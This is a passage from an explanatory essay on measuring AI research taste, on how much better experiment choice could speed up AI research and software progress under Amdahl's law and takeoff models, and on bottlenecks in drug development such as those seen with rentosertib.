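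This conclusion may be right for the models they tested, but those were mostly small or cheap models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The best of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the human papers for soundness and contribution, though lower for expected success. Reviewers also guessed that 86 per cent of the AI proposals came from AI, so they may have marked some down for that reason. Researchers had already carried out the work in the human papers, so many ideas that failed were probably never published.

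The evidence supports an AI advantage when the question is already set and feedback comes quickly. SnyderBench suggests that the advantage may extend to designing a study for a question the model has chosen itself. Nobody has shown a similar advantage in choosing the questions, but one would be hard to detect with these tests.

### How would we recognise better judgement than our own?

A model scores higher on TASTE, LabBench and IdeaTaste when it agrees with people, and on SnyderBench when it persuades them. If the model disagrees with people because its judgement is better, it loses marks.

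Suppose that each researcher in TASTE picks the better proposal with probability *p*, and that their mistakes are independent. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

For agreement of 77 per cent, *p*, the chance that a researcher is right, has to be about 87 per cent. A perfect judge would agree with a researcher whenever the researcher was right, and so would score about 87 per cent. In this case, a model could show better judgement than people by scoring above 77 per cent.

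But researchers often make the same mistakes. Suppose instead that there is a conventional opinion about each pair, which is right 80 per cent of the time and which each researcher follows 87 per cent of the time. Two researchers still agree 77 per cent of the time. The perfect judge now scores only about 72 per cent, which looks worse than human, while a model that always repeats the conventional opinion scores 87 per cent. We can't tell from the agreement rate alone which of these situations we are in.

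In 1930, a test based on geologists' opinions would have penalised a model for correctly favouring continental drift. Today's low scores don't necessarily reflect better judgement than the experts', however. A model that changes its choice when two proposals are presented in the opposite order is making an ordinary mistake. Tests based on expert opinion will become a bigger problem as models improve, because a model can only surpass experts by giving different answers from theirs.

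Baig and colleagues use human judgement because they see no other standard for the hardest tasks, such as research on the risks of future AI systems. They point out that a model able to predict experts' opinions would still be useful, since it could give researchers quick feedback. But training a model to agree with experts would also teach it their shared mistakes.

Scoring choices by what happens afterwards avoids this problem. TasteVal does this, as did BrainBench, where the task was to pick the summary that reported a study's real results. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), models predict which of two ideas will do better on a benchmark before anyone runs the experiments. Somebody still has to choose the benchmark, even if a model beats every human expert on such a test.

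Outcomes are harder to measure when researchers disagree about what counts as success. *TastyBench* tried measuring them by how quickly papers gathered citations, but describes this measure as flawed.

A better test would use pairs of proposals that a model and the experts rank differently. Researchers would carry out both projects, and judges would decide which had taught them more, without knowing which one the model had favoured. The judges could still share a blind spot, but they would be judging results rather than plans. In machine learning this need not cost much. If each project cost as much as one of Opus 5.5's attempts at TasteVal, running both projects in 100 pairs would cost about $56,000. In political science or biology, each project could take months or years.

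## How much faster would better reasoning make research?

How much a better reasoner speeds up research depends on how researchers spend their time. Faster thinking saves only the time they spend thinking, but better choices can also save some of the time they spend waiting for experiments.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If the part takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, then:

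speed-up of the whole job = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 50 spent thinking and writing code and 50 spent waiting for experiments. If thinking and coding become instant, the project still takes 50 days, so it is only twice as fast. A researcher who also needs 2.3 times less experimentation, as Claude Opus 5.5 did on TasteVal, waits about 22 days and finishes 4.6 times as fast.

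| Thinking and coding | Same experiments | 2.3 times less experimentation |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as now | 1 | 1.4 |
| 10 times faster | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Instant | 2 | 4.6 |

Choosing better experiments speeds up research more when thinking is already fast. At today's thinking speed, cutting experimentation by a factor of 2.3 makes the project only 1.4 times as fast. For a machine that already thinks ten times faster than people, infinitely fast thinking would speed up the project by only 10 per cent, while choosing better experiments would double its speed. The factor of 2.3 is uncertain, and its 95 per cent interval would put the figure of 4.6 anywhere from 2.3 to 8.7.

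Amdahl's law also assumes that every project needs its ingredients in fixed proportions. A team that gets code almost for free might test its ideas in simulations first, and so need less of whatever is still scarce. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows for this in a model of AI research where human labour is the scarce ingredient. If AI can do a share *α* of the tasks, then even unlimited AI labour can raise output by at most:

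greatest speed-up = (1 ÷ (1 − *α*)) to the power 1 ÷ (1 − *σ*)

Here *σ* measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. When it is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, and automating half the tasks at most doubles output. With the paper's value of 0.61, the limit is about sixfold. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit is tenfold under Amdahl's law, 100-fold if *σ* is 0.5, and about 370-fold if it is 0.61. Forecasts of very fast progress can therefore depend heavily on *σ*, which is hard to measure.

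### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI companies. The forecasters, who include Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, estimate when AI will take over all of a company's coding. In their model, progress after that depends mostly on research taste, which they measure by how much value a researcher gets from each experiment.

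To measure research taste, the forecasters compare the top researcher at a leading AI project with the median one. Their estimate of this gap relies on a small survey, so it reflects a few people's opinions. They then use the speed at which AI systems have passed through the human range on other measures to estimate how fast AI will cross the gap.

The model extends this trend beyond the best human, so a mistake in the survey could matter a lot. As an invented example, suppose the top researcher gets four times as much from each experiment as the median one, and AI takes two years to cross that gap, so its taste doubles every year. The model places its "superintelligent AI researcher" above the top researcher by twice the gap between the top and median researchers. Measured in ratios, this means it gets 16 times as much from each experiment as the top researcher, and AI needs another four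 years to reach it. If the true gap were only twofold, AI's taste would double every two years, and the superintelligent researcher would get only four times as much from each experiment as the top human.

The forecasters also assume that AI will eventually approach a limit on intelligence. They leave this limit out when they calculate the chance of a taste-only singularity, because they expect it to have little effect before superintelligence. They may be right, but nobody knows where the limit is.

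A taste-only singularity happens only if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's median settings, taste doesn't improve fast enough, and each doubling of research speed takes 20 per cent longer than the one before. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take 13 years. But in 38 per cent of his simulations the doublings get shorter, and in 17 per cent each takes at most about 0.7 times as long as the last. At 0.7 times, ten doublings would take about 19 months if the first again took six. Progress is faster in the full model because companies also get more computing power and better coding.

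Kokotajlo calls it the best available model of the process, but says he trusts its predictions about the speed of this final stage less than its predictions about when AI will reach that stage.

### Putting TasteVal into the forecast

Jaffe and Sherburn replaced one of the guessed values in the model with a measurement. They started from Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings, in which taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025.

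| | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Points on the index per doubling of taste | About 8 | 4.6 |
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median date for superintelligence | Mid-2030 | Late 2028 |

The measurement is too uncertain to settle the matter, because its 95 per cent interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points includes the value of 8 that it replaced. Before December 2025, a doubling took 15.7 points, many more than Kokotajlo assumed. The earlier forecast therefore relies entirely on a change of trend that is less than a year old.

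The substitution assumes that the new trend continues, that it extends to choosing problems, and that it holds for companies that run experiments on thousands of processors at once. TasteVal's researchers had one processor and ran one experiment at a time, so they could learn from each result before choosing the next experiment. A larger cluster lets a company run more experiments at once, but doesn't give it more chances to use earlier results in choosing later experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn think the multiplier for parallel experiments may be growing even faster, but they haven't measured it.

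If the multiplier kept doubling every three months, it would rise from 2.3 to about 147 in 18 months. At the earlier rate of one doubling every 14 months, it would reach only about 5.6. With a multiplier of 147, a researcher would need only 16 minutes of computing to match what an expert achieved in 40 hours. But if training a good enough solution takes an hour, even a perfect researcher can't exceed a multiplier of 40 without finding a faster way to train.

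### When could software progress sustain itself?

AI companies can improve their systems with more hardware or with better software, such as more efficient training methods. New chips and data centres take years, but software could improve much faster if AI did the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, examines whether software progress could keep accelerating on a fixed amount of hardware.

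They illustrate the idea with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AI researchers. What happens next depends on how many papers the next doubling takes:

| | Papers needed for each doubling | Months taken |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows down | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Progress speeds up | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

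In both cases, improvements get harder to find. Because the number of researchers doubles each time, progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last. In the second case, the model predicts infinite progress after eight months. Physical limits would stop this growth before then, though possibly only after enormous gains.

Davidson and Eth express this condition with a number *r*, the number of times software doubles whenever the total research ever done on it doubles. Their examples follow this rule:

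time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2 to the power (1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. If it is 0.7, each takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software that doubled in the first month would still improve about 30-fold within a year. If *r* is 3, each doubling takes 37 per cent less time than the last.

Historical estimates of *r* from Epoch AI are mostly above 1. They are 0.8 for chess programs, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic problem. Davidson and Eth think the true value for AI software may be 1 to 4, partly because these estimates leave out new abilities. They lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware, because researchers made the past progress while their computing power was growing. That range includes both a rapid slowdown, in which each doubling takes twice as long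 as the last (*r* = 0.5), and an explosion, in which each takes about 30 per cent less time (*r* = 2).

Researchers may be able to work around the shortage of computing power. Better software lets each experiment use less of it, and small experiments can sometimes predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. A better reasoner could also find flaws in an experiment before running it, and stop it as soon as the answer was clear.

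Training a new model takes months, which is another obstacle, but companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could finish in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left to improve the model.

### How good are the data?

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that the data behind this debate are too weak to settle it. Researchers often estimate the effort put into a field by counting its papers, but ideas move between fields. For example, language models use "residual connections", which owe much to work on image recognition. Nobody has a detailed record of software quality over time, so researchers have to assume it improved at a steady rate.

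Ho and Whitfill also tried using OpenAI's own resources to measure effort. Between 2022 and 2025, its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model software in general roughly tripled. Computing took about two thirds of the research budget, so they gave its growth two thirds of the weight. In terms of continuous growth rates:

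*r* ≈ 1.1 ÷ (⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This value is almost exactly at the threshold between slowing down and speeding up. It leaves out university research, which probably grew more slowly, so the true value may be higher.

The estimate falls sharply if the supply of computing stops growing. On the same assumptions, doubling the number of AI researchers would then raise research output by only 26 per cent. This cuts *r* to about 0.3 and brings all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates from paper counts below 1. The size of the cut depends on how well researchers can make up for missing experiments, which nobody has tested properly. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. This would also help show how much researchers can achieve with less hardware by making better choices.

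Their calculation assumes that additional AI researchers get no more out of each experiment than earlier ones did. If taste improved too, a fixed supply of computing would yield more each year, as if the company were buying more processors. Jaffe and Sherburn added this effect to the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). In the original model, AI progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch's index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been roughly 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, but think it has been rising.

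On TasteVal's trend, each extra point would also make the computing used for experiments about 16 per cent more productive. If AI did all the research, progress would then keep accelerating on its own for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. But if a third of the budget still went to human researchers, this would happen only in the upper half of their range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 per cent of spending. Ho and Whitfill's figures suggest that OpenAI spent about a third of its research budget on people until 2025, and probably much of the rest on experiments. Better taste therefore seems unlikely to make progress keep accelerating on its own until AI has replaced most human researchers.

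### What AI companies report

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its human researchers worked. If the agents were as productive per hour as people, this would be like having 4.1 times as many researchers. Even then, by Amdahl's law, a project that spends half its time waiting for experiments would become only 1.6 times as fast.

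The agents were probably less productive than that. A person had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. OpenAI also expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of agent use, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

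Computing power seems to be one of the main constraints. In August, new security rules led OpenAI to cut the processors it used for one group of training experiments by 59 per cent in a week. Other experiments used about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments to run, so choosing the best ones could help a lot.

A second *Research acceleration* report from OpenAI (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

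An agent that fails on about half its tasks can still save a lot of time if its work is quick to check. Suppose a task takes a person 180 minutes, and giving it to an agent and checking the result takes 15. If the agent succeeds 46 per cent of the time and the person does the task whenever it fails, the average falls to about 112 minutes. If handing over the task and checking the result takes 90 minutes instead, the average rises to about 187.

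Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such figures contradict influential forecasts. He calculates how long a task can be, in human working time, before an AI system's success rate falls below 80 per cent. Projections from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours for the best models in September, but his estimate from OpenAI's internal data is about 12 minutes. Even for the same model, the projection was 33 times too long. His critics have pointed out that some tasks researchers give to agents may be impossible, so the real gap could be smaller. Still, anyone using benchmarks to predict when AI will replace researchers should allow for a large difference between tidy tests and real work.

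The most detailed outside study still points to considerable acceleration. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team from the evaluation group spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included models from other companies. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

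Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a doubling of speed does not by itself show that the acceleration will compound. If AI made every researcher twice as productive and then stopped raising their productivity, progress would stay twice as fast but would not accelerate further. For progress to keep accelerating, AI would have to keep raising productivity faster than new improvements became harder to find. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

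### A century in a decade?

AI companies can run many experiments in hours, which researchers in most other sciences can't do. MacAskill and Moorhouse still argue that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress within a decade, mainly because AI research labour could grow far faster than the number of human scientists ever has.

By Amdahl's law, making a single project ten times as fast requires speeding up steps that take up at least 90 per cent of its time. If a fifth of the time is unavoidable waiting, the project can be at most five times as fast, however many AI researchers work on it.

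A field can progress faster by running more projects at once, even if each project takes as long as before. If every new drug takes ten years to develop and laboratories start ten times as many, then after ten years, ten times as many drugs will reach patients each year. But if each project depends on the result of the last, ten of them will still take a century. MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate is therefore more plausible for technology as a whole, which includes mathematics and software, than for medicine.

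Another argument for a limit on the speed-up is the "novelty bottleneck". AI can handle decisions that resemble those in its training data, but people may have to make the ones that are new. If these decisions take up a tenth of the work, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to tenfold. This limit is only as reliable as the one-tenth figure, and AI may reduce the share of work that people have to do. The models tested on TasteVal invented no new methods, which supports the argument, but at least one of OpenAI's mathematical proofs used a completely new construction.

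### A drug designed with AI

In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave rentosertib, a drug it had found with AI, to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial. The drug is for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico says it took about 18 months to go from searching for a target protein to choosing a candidate drug in early 2021. The company then spent more than five years on laboratory tests, smaller trials and preparations for Phase 3. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

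The whole process would take about ten years. If the AI had found the drug instantly, patients would get it only about 18 months sooner, making the process roughly 1.2 times as fast.

Better reasoning could not have replaced the later trials, because they were needed to collect data that nobody yet had. In the Phase 2 trial, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Average lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. With fewer than 20 patients in most groups, the trial was too small and short to show how well the drug works over a year or to reveal rare side effects.

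Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, but Americans outside the trials could not get the vaccine until December. Instant design would have saved less than 1 per cent of that time. Eleven months was still far quicker than usual. Companies and governments saved most of the time by running stages of testing in parallel and paying for manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccine worked, rather than by thinking faster.

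### Which delays could better choices shorten?

Drug companies lose much of their time and money on drugs that fail. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. In 2024 Eric Minikel and his colleagues found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetic evidence linked their target to the disease. Companies could have used some of this evidence earlier, so better choices would probably have avoided some failures. Such choices would produce more useful drugs even if each trial took just as long.

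Recruiting patients also causes delays that people can reduce. The British RECOVERY trial enrolled its first COVID-19 patient in March 2020, and 89 days later its organisers announced that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among the sickest patients. They used a simple design and recruited through hospitals across the country, while other teams were running trials too small to show whether a treatment worked. Many of those teams could have joined a larger trial, but only if hospitals and regulators had cooperated.

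Researchers can sometimes get results faster by measuring an early sign of the outcome. In HIV trials, they can tell within weeks whether a drug is working by measuring the amount of virus in the blood, instead of waiting for patients to become ill. But early signs can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to save lives, until a large trial found that two of the drugs increased deaths. A better reasoner might have been more suspicious of the drugs, but would still have needed the trial to find out whether they saved lives.

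Cell growth also takes time. One cell becomes about a million after 20 doublings, which take nearly three weeks for human cells that divide once a day, but less than seven hours for bacteria that divide every 20 minutes. A researcher can therefore save weeks by choosing a faster organism, provided it behaves enough like the slower one. Some biologists study ageing in the African turquoise killifish, which lives only a few months, instead of in mice, which live two or three years. Neither animal can show directly whether a treatment helps people live longer.

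When a question is about what happens over a period of time, no choice of experiment can shorten that period. To find out whether a drug is safe to take for five years, doctors need people to take it for five years. Larger trials can detect rarer side effects, but not ones that haven't happened yet.

A rough example shows how much of the total time each kind of delay might account for. The figures are invented, but the total is close to that for rentosertib:

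| Stage | Years now | Better reasoning alone | With full cooperation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the drug | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Planning trials and recruiting patients | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Following patients | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Official review | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Total | 10 | 7.5 | 3.75 |

Better reasoning alone makes this project 1.3 times as fast. If hospitals, funders and regulators also act on the better reasoners' advice, the project becomes 2.7 times as fast, which is still well short of tenfold. More than half of the time it still takes is spent following patients. But if the company also chose its drugs so well that 26 per cent succeeded instead of 10 per cent, the same number of trials would produce 2.6 times as many useful drugs.
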